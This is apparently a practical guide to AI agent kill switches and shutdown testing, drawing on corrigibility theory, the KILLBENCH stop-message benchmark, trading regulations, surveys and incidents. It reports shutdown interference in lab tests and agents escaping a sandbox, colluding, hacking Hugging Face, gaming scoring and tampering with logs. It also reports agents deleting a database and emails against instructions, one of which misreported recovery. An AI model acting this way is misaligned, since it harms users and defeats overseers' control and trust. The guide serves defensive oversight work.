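Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, including being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of it, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. For example, an agent that wants what is best for the company might be considering a payment that it believes has a 70% chance of being genuine and worth $1,000 to the company, and a 30% chance of being fraudulent and costing $2,000. Paying at once is worth 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $2,000 = $100 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. Waiting for a manager who always decides correctly is worth 0.7 × $1,000 = $700 on average, because the manager blocks the fraud. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave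 the switch working. If it were certain that the payment was genuine, it would gain nothing by waiting. If it were uncertain but the manager decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only $50, so the agent would do better to pay at once.

The game also helps explain why the source of a request matters. The manager's decision is useful to the agent as evidence of what the company wants. A line planted in a file provides no such evidence, so an agent that can't tell the two apart has less reason to obey either. But the game describes an ideal reasoner with a known aim, and nobody has shown that language models decide this way.

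Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests. However, Thorstad notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up on three leading models. Operators can't count on every instruction being clear, which is another reason to keep the stop control out of the agent's reach.

### Stopping an agent that someone else runs

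A website's owner may want to stop a stranger's agent, such as one collecting customers' personal details. The owner can't end the agent's loop or revoke its model key, but can put text on the site for the agent to read. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure how often such text stops an agent.

The experiment tested agents on 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment and scanning websites for vulnerabilities. The second page each agent visited contained text telling it to stop. The experiment compared four kinds of this text, including a plain legal notice and a message that software had refined by trial and error.

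Each run had one of four outcomes. The agent could refuse before it saw the text, stop as soon as it read the text, stop after doing part of the harmful task, or never stop. The main measure leaves out agents that refused on their own, because the text can't take credit for those:

Conditional stop rate = immediate stops ÷ (all runs − refusals before the text)

If 20 of 100 agents refused on their own and 40 of the other 80 stopped when they read the text, the rate would be 50%.

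The refined message had the highest average rate, at 47.1%. The legal notice averaged 22.6%, and the weakest text 3.7%. The best single combination of model and text reached 98%, but results depended heavily on the model. Averaged over all four texts, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4. These rates also overstate what would happen on a real website, because every agent that reached the second page received the text, while on a real website an agent might never open the page that contains it.

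The person running a harmful agent can also instruct it in advance to ignore stopping messages. When Lee and colleagues did this with Grok 4.3, the refined message immediately stopped 31% of runs, down from 71% without the instruction.

The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. An agent using GPT-5.2 normally completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks, but it completed only 22% with the refined message on the site and fewer than 2% with the legal notice. A supplier that put such a notice on its ordering portal might stop a thief's agent, but it would very probably stop its customers' agents too. Lee and colleagues conclude that stopping only the harmful agents remains unsolved.

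KILLBENCH is therefore a poor guide to how well a company can stop its own agents, because the company has controls that don't depend on the model's compliance and can use them on one agent without affecting the others. Even a website's owner can suspend an agent's account if the agent has to log in, which is a stronger control than an instruction to stop.

### Combining a request with an enforced stop

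Asking an agent to stop can still be useful after the company has secured the dangerous tools. Ending a process abruptly may leave an invoice half processed, while an agent that complies can finish a record and report what it has done. Munirathinam recommends the request as a graceful first step that leaves an audit trail, but recommends that the operator rely on enforcement.

For an ordinary fault in accounts payable, staff could close the payment gateway first and then ask all three agents to stop and list the invoices they were handling. After 30 seconds, the framework would end the loops whether or not the agents had replied. During those 30 seconds, the agents could make up to ten more tool calls, but none could release a payment. The agents could still send emails or edit supplier records, so staff who suspect an attacker should skip the request and cut off all access at once.

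A model may reply "I have stopped" without having stopped, so staff still need to check the listed invoices against the payment system.

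## Running a shutdown test and judging the result

A model's output saying it has stopped, a success message from the identity service and a closed payment gateway each cover only part of a shutdown. To find out whether the parts work together, a company has to stop a running agent and check the result. There appears to be no standard procedure for testing this with AI agents, but companies can borrow one from IT contingency planning and from algorithmic trading, where software can lose money faster than people can react.

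### From discussion to a real stop

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes exercises from tests. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do in an emergency. In a functional exercise, they carry out their duties in a simulated environment. A test uses measurable results to check whether the systems themselves work, in conditions as close as possible to everyday operation.

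The accounts-payable company could begin with an hour's discussion, which costs little and may reveal that two managers each thought the other could order the stop. But a discussion won't show that the payments sub-agent keeps paying after someone presses the button. For that, the company needs a shutdown test:

1. Choose the agent and a scenario, such as an invoice that gets the agents to pay a stranger.
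2. Name the person who may order the stop, and a deputy.
3. Write down what counts as a pass.
4. Prepare a safe copy of the agent, or transactions that the company can reverse.
5. Start real work with many steps.
6. Issue the stop while the work is in progress.
7. Watch the outside systems for late effects.
8. Try to restart the agent without permission.
9. Reconcile the agent's records with what happened.
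10. Restore service.

The scenario can be short. Grance and colleagues found that participants given a long, detailed scenario often spend more time analyzing it than meeting the exercise's objectives.

### Who may order the stop

Grance and colleagues suggest asking who has the authority to activate an emergency plan, and what would happen if key staff were injured and couldn't come in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells teams to decide who can stop an agent before deploying it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company should record the answer in its inventory of agents. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms. Most had complete inventories of their algorithms, but some didn't name the people approved to operate each one.

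At the accounts-payable company, the security analyst on duty could order the stop, with the finance systems manager as deputy. Both need a working emergency login and written permission to halt payments without asking anyone. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, technical teams may know how to disconnect a system, while business teams know what an interruption could affect. So the two groups need to agree on this permission in advance.

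The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, requires compliance staff to have contact at all times with the people who can use the firm's kill function. Firms must also periodically test their emergency contact channels, including those used outside trading hours. The accounts-payable company could do the same by running one test at night with the analyst's phone switched off. This might reveal that the deputy's password has expired, which a test of the software alone would miss.

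The people responding to a test shouldn't know its details in advance. Managers need to approve the date because a test can disrupt the business. But if an analyst knows that a fraudulent invoice will arrive at ten o'clock, the detection time is meaningless. The company could tell responders the week of the test, but not the hour.

### What to measure

The company should set the pass marks before the test. Otherwise, a team that records a halt time of 110 seconds may then choose a two-minute limit so that it passes.

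| Measure | How to measure it | Pass mark in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first wrong action until a responder recognises the fault | 10 minutes |
| Time to decide | From recognition of the fault to the stop command | 5 minutes |
| Halt time | From the stop command to the last effect | 60 seconds |
| Late effects | Effects after the responder receives word that the agents have stopped | None |
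| Agents reached | Agents and sub-agents whose loops ended, out of all those involved | 3 of 3 |
| Restarts prevented | Restart attempts that failed, out of all attempts | All |
| Unrelated services disrupted | Other software that failed because of the stop | None |
| Time to recover | From the stop command until normal work resumes and staff have accounted for every invoice | 4 hours |

The company sets its own pass marks. Before choosing a halt time of 60 seconds, for example, it has to decide whether it could accept 20 bad tool calls in that time.

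Detection ends when a person recognises the fault, which may be long after an alert reaches an inbox. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that the trading firm's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened on 1 August 2012. Nobody acted on them, and Knight lost more than $460 million that day. If Knight had measured detection by the time of the first email, it would have recorded an excellent result.

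Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A company should therefore report undetected faults separately from the average detection time. If responders notice four of ten planted faults after an average of six minutes and miss the other six, reporting only "six minutes" is misleading. The test director can set a one-hour limit for detection and then order the stop, so that the team can still measure the rest of the response.

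If the inventory is incomplete, the company could record a perfect score of two agents stopped out of two while the payments sub-agent kept making payments. The test team should therefore use the credentials that appear in the outside systems to count the agents.

### A safe copy with real work

Published guidance differs on where to run a test. Grance and colleagues prefer testing on the systems a company uses every day, but accept a replica when a test could disrupt the business. The European Commission requires trading firms to run their annual stress tests, which cover the kill function, without affecting live trading. For an agent that pays suppliers, it is safer to test on a replica first.

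The copy should have the same framework version, token lifetimes, schedules and gateway rules as the original. It should connect to a stand-in for the bank that records every payment instruction. It also needs its own credentials, or the responder may revoke the real agent's tokens by mistake. The test team should replace suppliers' email addresses with its own.

A copy may still differ from the live system in ways nobody has noticed, such as a nightly job that exists only on the live system. So once the copy passes, the company can test the live agent by having it make small payments between the company's own accounts, which can be sent back. The FCA saw trading firms do something similar when they introduced algorithms, placing small pilot trades in the live market and watching them closely.

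A live test shouldn't take place during the month-end rush. Grance and colleagues also say that any member of the test team should be able to end a test immediately if it threatens serious disruption. The team can't rely on the kill switch to end the test, because the switch itself may fail, so someone at the payment system should be ready to block the agents' account by hand.

The agents have to be busy when the test team stops them, because stopping an idle agent proves very little. The team could load 50 invoices, queue a batch of payments for later and wait until all three agents are working. It should stop them at a different point in each run, since stopping between two payments is easier than stopping during one.

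The volume of work during the test matters too. The European Commission requires trading firms to test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Under the same rule, if the accounts-payable agents reached 60 calls a minute during their busiest recent month end, the company would test the stop at 120.

### Issuing the stop and watching for late effects

The responder should use the controls and the emergency login that would be available in a real incident. If a developer stops the agents with a command that only developers know, the test doesn't show what the analyst on duty could do. An observer records when the responder gives the command and when the control panel reports success. The clocks on all the systems have to agree, because a difference of 30 seconds could make a payment made after the shutdown look like one made before it.

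The observers take their evidence from the payment system, the supplier database and the mail server rather than the control panel. Suppose the responder gives the command at 10:10:00 and the panel shows all three agents as stopped at 10:10:20. The payment system then records payments at 10:10:50 and 10:11:50, both from calls that were already running on background threads. The halt time is 110 seconds, measured from the command to the last payment, and the two payments count as late effects.

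The observers need to keep watching until the slowest remaining route has closed. If tokens last an hour, a batch is due at 10:30, and the agents are scheduled to restart at 6:00 the next morning, the team can't declare a pass before 6:00 unless it moves the restart earlier. Someone should also enter a small payment by hand and check that it appears in the log. If it doesn't, the log may show no late effects only because it isn't working.

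### Restarting, reconciling and restoring service

Next, the test team tries to start the agents again. It can send a new invoice to the mailbox, let the schedule run, reboot the server and try to get a new token with an old refresh token. Each attempt should fail until the person who approves restarts allows one. The European Commission requires a similar lock in trading systems, which must disable themselves after a set number of repeated executions and stay disabled until a designated employee re-enables them.

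Before the approved restart, staff have to find out what happened to each of the 50 invoices. The agents' log might list 30 payments while the payment system lists 32, because the log ended before the two late payments went out. Agents that resumed from their log would pay two suppliers twice. The European Commission likewise requires trading firms to reconcile their logs with the records of trading venues and brokers. Staff should mark each invoice as paid, unpaid, pending or unknown, and return only the unpaid ones to the agents.

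A stop can also erase an agent's progress. NHIMG's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?*, an undated page on a trade site, recommends storing the state of the work separately from the agent's authority to act. The source is weak, but the advice is sensible because it would let the company give the list of unpaid invoices to agents with new credentials, without reviving any of the old ones.

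The company can then restore service in stages. Staff first remove anything the test planted in the agents' memory and undo any changes to supplier records. The agents can start with read-only access, and staff can restore their ability to make payments last.

Employees may have to pay urgent invoices by hand during a shutdown, so the test should include a few manual payments. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* recommends a fallback plan for a company's most important processes in case the model they rely on becomes unavailable, and the same plan would help during an agent shutdown. If only one employee remembers how to release a payment manually, the test will show this through a long recovery time.

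### Six cases to include

An ordinary stop on an ordinary morning is the easiest case. The company should also test the conditions most likely to defeat the stop.

| Case | How to set it up | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel actions | Start two payments in the same step just before the stop | Either payment goes out after the reported stop |
| Sub-agents | Run the payments sub-agent on another server with its own token | It keeps working after the main agent stops |
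| Queued jobs | Queue a batch for half an hour after the stop | The batch goes out |
| Expired administrator session | Let the responder's login expire before the alarm | The responder can't sign in again within five minutes |
| Unavailable identity service | Block access to the authorization server | The responder has no other way to stop payments |
| Wrong agent selected | Have the alarm name the expenses agent | The responder doesn't notice, or can't reverse the mistake |

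The team should first test each case separately, so that it can tell what caused a failure. It can then combine the cases. For instance, an expired session is much harder to deal with if the identity service is also down, because the responder can't sign in again.

Several of these cases depend on revoking credentials, which companies may have planned but never tried. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tells companies to ask how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

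If a responder stops the wrong agent, a legitimate process halts while the fraud continues. The amount of disruption depends on the switch. Axios reports that MuleSoft's kill switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, so choosing the wrong level could interrupt every agent in the company. The observers should record how long the responder takes to notice the mistake, stop the right agent and release the one stopped by mistake.

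The European Commission requires trading firms to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for every order. If the accounts-payable company keeps a similar log of its agents' payments, the wrong-agent case will test whether responders can quickly find the right entry.

### Where the time goes

In the example test, the responder took six minutes to detect the fault and four to decide to stop the agents, which took 110 seconds to halt.

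- Total time: 360 + 240 + 110 = 710 seconds, or 11 minutes 50 seconds
- Tool calls at 20 a minute: 710 ÷ 60 × 20 = about 237
- Share of the time spent halting: 110 ÷ 710 = about 15%

237 is an upper estimate because the calculation treats the agents as working at full speed until their last effect. It still shows where an improvement would help most.

| Change | Total time | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
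| None | 11 min 50 s | 237 |
| Halt in 10 seconds instead of 110 | 10 min 10 s | 203 |
| Detect in 3 minutes instead of 6 | 8 min 50 s | 177 |
| Decide in 1 minute instead of 4 | 8 min 50 s | 177 |
| Detect in 3 minutes and decide in 1 | 5 min 50 s | 117 |

A switch eleven times faster would save 34 calls. Letting the analyst decide without first contacting a manager might save 60 calls, and the company wouldn't need to buy anything.

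The engineering blog post *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (tianpan.co, 2026) estimates an incident's minimum cost by multiplying the rate of damage by the time between the decision to stop and the actual stop. In its example, an agent makes 50 paid requests a second at five cents each, or $2.50 a second. At that rate, a halt time of 110 seconds would cost $275. This is a good way to price a slow switch, but it leaves out any damage done before the decision. In the accounts payable case, it would count about 37 of the 237 calls.

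Knight's losses show how expensive the earlier stages can be. A faulty order router sent millions of orders into the market over about 45 minutes, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, and a fast switch would have helped only once someone knew that the router was the cause. Knight also had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned or for guiding staff through a serious incident.

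Halt time matters more when software triggers the stop. If an automatic rule detects the fault and issues the stop within ten seconds, a halt time of 110 seconds accounts for about 92% of the total time, so a faster switch is the obvious next improvement. If the switch doesn't work at all, the agents keep running however quickly people react.

### What repeated tests prove

One successful test shows that a stop can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it will. If a stop fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

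p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |

For more than about 30 tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. Thirty clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%, but that limit isn't an estimate of how often the switch fails. A switch that failed one time in 20 would still pass 30 tests in a row about 21% of the time.

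If the company orders four emergency stops a year, a 10% failure rate would cause one failed stop every two and a half years on average, and a 1% rate would cause one every 25 years. Thirty tests may be enough for an agent that sorts invoices, but the company has good reason to run 300 for an agent that pays them.

The calculation only works if the tests are independent. If the team repeats the same invoice 30 times in one afternoon while the same administrator stays logged in, it learns almost nothing about an expired session or a busy month end. Splitting 30 clean tests evenly between the six cases gives each case only five, which still leaves a possible failure rate of 45% for each. The company should therefore test every case once before repeating any. One run will expose a fault that occurs every time, such as a stop command that never reaches the payments sub-agent, so repeat runs are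 only needed to find intermittent faults.

A single failure in 30 tests raises the upper limit to about 15%. More importantly, the team needs to find and fix the cause, then restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Reporting only the 29 successful runs would be dishonest.

Three hundred tests are practical if a script runs them. At ten minutes each, they take 50 hours on one copy of the agent or five hours on ten. But a script can't measure how quickly a tired analyst recognises a fault, and analysts who have done 30 drills won't react as they would to their first incident. The company can run the technical part hundreds of times and the full exercise a few times a year. It should report the number of runs for each separately.

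### When to test again

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that the company tested. Knight's loss began with an old trading feature that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but left in its software. The feature relied on code that counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved that code and didn't retest the feature. In 2012, a technician missed one of eight servers during an update, and new orders activated the old feature on that server. It kept sending orders because the counting code no longer stopped it.

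A change to an agent can break its kill switch without anyone noticing. A new library for the payment tool may run calls on a background thread, a new sub-agent adds another token to revoke, and a new model may request several payments at once instead of one at a time.

The European Commission requires further testing after any substantial change to a trading system or to its access to a trading venue. Firms must also record who made each material change to the software, who approved it and when. The FCA found that most of the firms it reviewed clearly defined a material change, and that some also looked for changes their staff had wrongly classified as minor.

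A material change to an agent could be any change to its tools, credentials, framework, model, schedule or gateway rules. The company could run all six cases once after each material change, and repeat the full series when it changes the framework or the gateway, because the stop depends most directly on those two.

Grance and colleagues note that high staff turnover may also call for more frequent tests. An annual test is a reasonable minimum even if nothing seems to have changed, because a bank or identity provider can alter its service without the company noticing. The European Commission requires trading firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm.

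### The result sheet

Grance and colleagues recommend a short discussion immediately after a test and a written report a few days later. Management should hear about a serious failure straight away. In the accounts-payable test, two payments went out after the reported stop, so the company should restrict the live agent that day.

The report should start with a single page that marks each item as passed, failed or untested. If the company leaves untested items blank, a manager may assume they passed. An overall percentage would also be misleading. In the example test, six of the eight measures passed, but two payments still went through.

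- **Agent:** accounts-payable agent, version 14, with both sub-agents
- **Test:** 6 October 2026, on a copy with a stand-in for the bank
- **Person who ordered the stop:** security analyst on duty
- **Decision:** a manager must approve every payment until the agent passes a new test
- **Next test:** after the repair, then after any material change or within a year

| Item | Required | Result | Status |
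|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | Passed |
| Time to decide | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Passed |
| Halt time | 60 seconds | 110 seconds | Failed |
| Late effects | None | 2 payments | Failed |
| Agents reached | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Passed |
| Restarts prevented | All | 4 of 4 | Passed |
| Unrelated services disrupted | None | None | Passed |
| Time to recover | 4 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes | Passed |
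| Case: parallel actions | No late payment | 2 late payments in the first run | Failed |
| Case: sub-agents | All stop | No failures in 30 runs, so the rate could still be about 10% | Passed |
| Case: queued jobs | No batch goes out | No failures in 30 runs, so the rate could still be about 10% | Passed |
| Case: expired administrator session | New login within 5 minutes | 3 minutes, in one run | Passed |
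| Case: unavailable identity service | Payments stop by another route | No run yet | Untested |
| Case: wrong agent selected | Responder notices and corrects the mistake | No run yet | Untested |

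## What surveys and incidents show about stopping agents

Companies rarely publish the results of shutdown tests, so most public evidence on whether operators can stop their agents comes from surveys and incidents. Surveys cover many companies but record only what respondents say. Incidents show what people and systems did under pressure, but quick, successful shutdowns seldom make the news.

### Three surveys and their questions

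The best-known figures come from two companies with something to sell. Kiteworks sells software for controlling sensitive data, and WRITER sells AI agents.

The claim that 60% of organisations can't quickly stop a misbehaving agent comes from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025). Its results table lists the control only as "Kill switch", which 60% of organisations did not have in place and 34% planned to add. Kiteworks did not publish the wording of the question, and it described the result as an inability to "quickly terminate" an agent, which is a stronger claim than lacking a kill switch. A company may be able to revoke an agent's credentials within a minute without having a control by that name, and a kill switch may take an hour to work. Kiteworks also discloses that it used AI to analyse the data and that this can introduce errors.

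Kiteworks ran a larger follow-up survey in the second quarter of 2026. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) puts the share of organisations with a kill switch at 30% in some places and 21% in others. According to a note, the 30% have a formal, documented ability to end an agent's operations on demand, and the survey measured automated session termination separately. The 21% may count only automated switches, because Kiteworks describes the other 79% as having "no automated mechanism" to terminate an agent. But Kiteworks compares both figures with the 60% that lacked a switch in the earlier survey, so the reported share without one rises to 70% in one comparison and 79% in another.

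Kiteworks concludes that the gap widened. If both surveys had used the same question and random samples, the margin of error on the difference between 60% and 70% would be about eight points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But the later survey counted only formal, documented switches, which may be a stricter test, and half of its respondents were in the EU or the UK. The result therefore doesn't show that companies lost switches they used to have.

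WRITER asked executives how confident they were that they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was causing financial or reputational damage. Its press release says that 35% "aren't very confident". WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the same 35% as executives who "couldn't immediately" do so, and WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) says that 23% "can't stop a rogue agent". The 23% may be the executives who gave the most pessimistic answer, but that is a guess. The 35% might include executives who felt fairly confident and whose companies could stop their agents.

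WRITER's breakdown of respondents lists departments such as finance, legal and sales, but not IT or security. Respondents who doubt that their company could stop an agent may not have asked the people who would do it.

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | What the answer describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks forecast | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders | Whether a "kill switch" was in place | 60% had none |
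| Kiteworks follow-up, documented switch | Second quarter of 2026 | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | A formal, documented way to end an agent | 70% had none |
| Kiteworks follow-up, second figure | Second quarter of 2026 | The same 459 people | Apparently an automated way to end an agent | 79% had none |
| WRITER survey | 17 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 1,200 executives, alongside 1,200 employees | Confidence in being able to "pull the plug" | 35% weren't very confident |

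The 60%, 70% and 35% figures can't be meaningfully averaged, even when weighted by the number of respondents, because an executive's confidence in a kill switch doesn't show whether the company has one. The surveys also covered companies of different sizes. In the Kiteworks forecast, 97% of respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, while 42% of WRITER's respondents came from companies with fewer than 1,000.

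### How many of these companies had an agent to stop

An organisation with no AI in production has little use for a kill switch, yet Kiteworks counts it among those without one. In the second survey, only 64% of organisations had deployed AI in production. If every organisation with a documented switch was in that group, the calculation is:

- Organisations with a documented switch: 30% of the whole sample
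- Organisations with AI in production: 64% of the whole sample
- Highest possible share of AI users with a switch: 30 ÷ 64 = 47%

At least 53% of the organisations using AI therefore lacked a documented switch, which is less alarming than 70%. Even this group includes organisations that run only chatbots or internal assistants, which may not act on other systems.

The forecast's 60% has a similar problem. Among organisations just starting with AI, 79% had no kill switch, compared with 46% of technology companies, so part of the 60% describes organisations that had few agents or none. They will still need a switch if their plans go ahead.

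### What the answers leave unknown about tested ability

Only one published figure directly measures testing. Kiteworks found that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The other 77% had not necessarily tested it. At least 53% of these organisations had no documented kill switch, so at least 30% lacked one but were not in the "never tested" group. Some may have tested an informal method, and others may have chosen a different answer, such as not knowing.

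Respondents who reported a test could have meant anything from clicking "stop" on an idle agent to halting a busy payments agent with a batch in its queue. None of the published results includes the halt time, the number of late effects or the version of the agent tested.

Respondents may also be wrong about their own systems. In the second Kiteworks survey, 33% of organisations said they forwarded logs of AI data access to a central security system, but only 29% said they produced such logs at all. Kiteworks acknowledges that the answers are inconsistent and treats both as upper limits. It also found that 49% of respondents couldn't name their company's logging platform without asking a colleague. Kiteworks defends its scores as measures of controls that either exist or don't, but the scores rely on the same respondents' answers.

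*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of enterprises in a survey of 2,527 decision-makers by the communications company Sinch had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature governance, which might mean that they notice more faults or that they run more agents. These companies can evidently withdraw an agent when they decide to. But replacing a chatbot over two weeks also counts as a rollback, so the figures don't show whether the companies could have stopped an agent within a minute.

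A more useful survey would ask when the company last stopped a running agent in a test, how long the agent's effects continued after the stop, and whether anyone checked the outside systems. Many respondents probably wouldn't know, which would also be informative.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is the best-documented case of an operator failing to stop its agents in time. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure its models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. The agents left their test environment, communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to obtain solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the main driver was an internal research model working under reduced safeguards. OpenAI published a timeline of its response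 in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Stage of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access | Early detection |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to ExploitGym. On-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required | Detection, and a decision to continue |
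| 5 July | After a shared service fails, responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials | Partial containment |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | Decision to restart |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Undetected |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Undetected by OpenAI |
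| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | Detection by the victim |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | Detection |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, stops the active ExploitGym runs and blocks new ones | Attribution and containment |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has shut down | Wider containment |
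| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it | Wider containment |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had found after 23 July | Late discovery |

Containment came 23 days after the June alert and 12 days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI stopped the evaluation about a day after the 19 July alert arrived, and first disclosed its role on 21 July.

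The on-call staff on 27 June had an alert and knew which evaluation had caused it, but they misjudged how serious the activity was. A faster kill switch wouldn't have corrected that misjudgement. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

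Stopping the run on 27 June might only have delayed the break-in. On 5 July, responders cut off the compromised service, then removed a shared credential and blocked known weaknesses. But two days later the evaluations were running again. One internal team had seen the agents exchanging messages in May, yet when the evaluations restarted, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of those messages or know how the agents were working together.

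The companies identified the source of the break-in partly by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could withdraw them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after discovering the break-in, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Until OpenAI made contact, neither company knew that they were both investigating the same agents.

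The clean-up shows how much an agent can leave behind. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, stopped six of their programs and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Revoking the credentials OpenAI had given the agents might not have closed those accounts. The day before, agents from a different model had found access keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. The version discovered after 23 July also shows that a report of a complete shutdown is only as reliable as the inventory it is based on, although OpenAI doesn't report that this version did any harm.

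### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six-day investigation at OpenAI's premises. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July. They found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system, and some tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering is another reason to check outside systems' records, rather than the agents' own logs, to confirm that agents have stopped.

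The investigators can't confirm most of OpenAI's account of its response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their report lists a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. The alert of 19 July, the attribution and the shutdown all came after 13 July, so the public evidence for them comes mainly from OpenAI. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July supports one part of the sequence. OpenAI also says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

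### What carries over to a company's agents

OpenAI was evaluating these research agents on tasks about attacking software, and had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI found that its ChatGPT framework and standing instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, and that its automatic review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they are a good reason not to expect an invoice agent to behave like this.

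The operator's mistakes apply more readily to other settings than the agents' behaviour does. An accounts-payable team might trace an alert to the month-end payment run and decide that no action is needed, much as the on-call staff did on 27 June. It might also fix one faulty tool and restart the agents before anyone has read their messages to one another. To prevent this, the company could require a written explanation of the agents' behaviour, as well as a list of repairs, before a restart.

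The first warning may also come from outside, such as from a supplier who notices a strange email before the company's monitoring detects it. Hugging Face, for example, found the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own agents. The company should publish a contact for such reports and route them to someone who can order a stop. After stopping the agents, staff should search for accounts, keys and schedules the agents created, because these will not be in the original inventory.

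### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he managed to recover it.

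Lemkin had the authority to stop the agent, but it deleted the database too quickly for him to intervene, and he learned of the deletion only afterwards. A stop command could not restore the data by then. He recovered it from a backup, which he nearly didn't try because the agent had told him it wouldn't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, which would have kept the agent away from the live data.

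The second case went wrong at a different point. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw framework to review her email inbox and suggest what to delete. She told it not to act without her approval. By her account on X, it began deleting messages anyway. She watched this on her phone and sent the agent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to its host computer and ended it there.

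Yue detected the problem almost at once and needed nobody else's authorisation to stop the agent, but from her phone she could only send the model another request. A button to end the process remotely or revoke the agent's access to the mailbox would have saved many of the messages. Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction when the framework shortened the agent's history to make room for a large inbox. The agent had worked well on a smaller test inbox, so her test had missed the condition that caused the failure.

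Sometimes the people at risk can't issue a stop command. Kiteworks describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. The targets could block access to their own systems, but only the attackers or Anthropic could stop the agents.

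| Case | Main limit | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agents, June and July 2026 | The decisions on 27 June and 7 July, then detection | Treating the first alert as serious and understanding the agents' messages before the restart |
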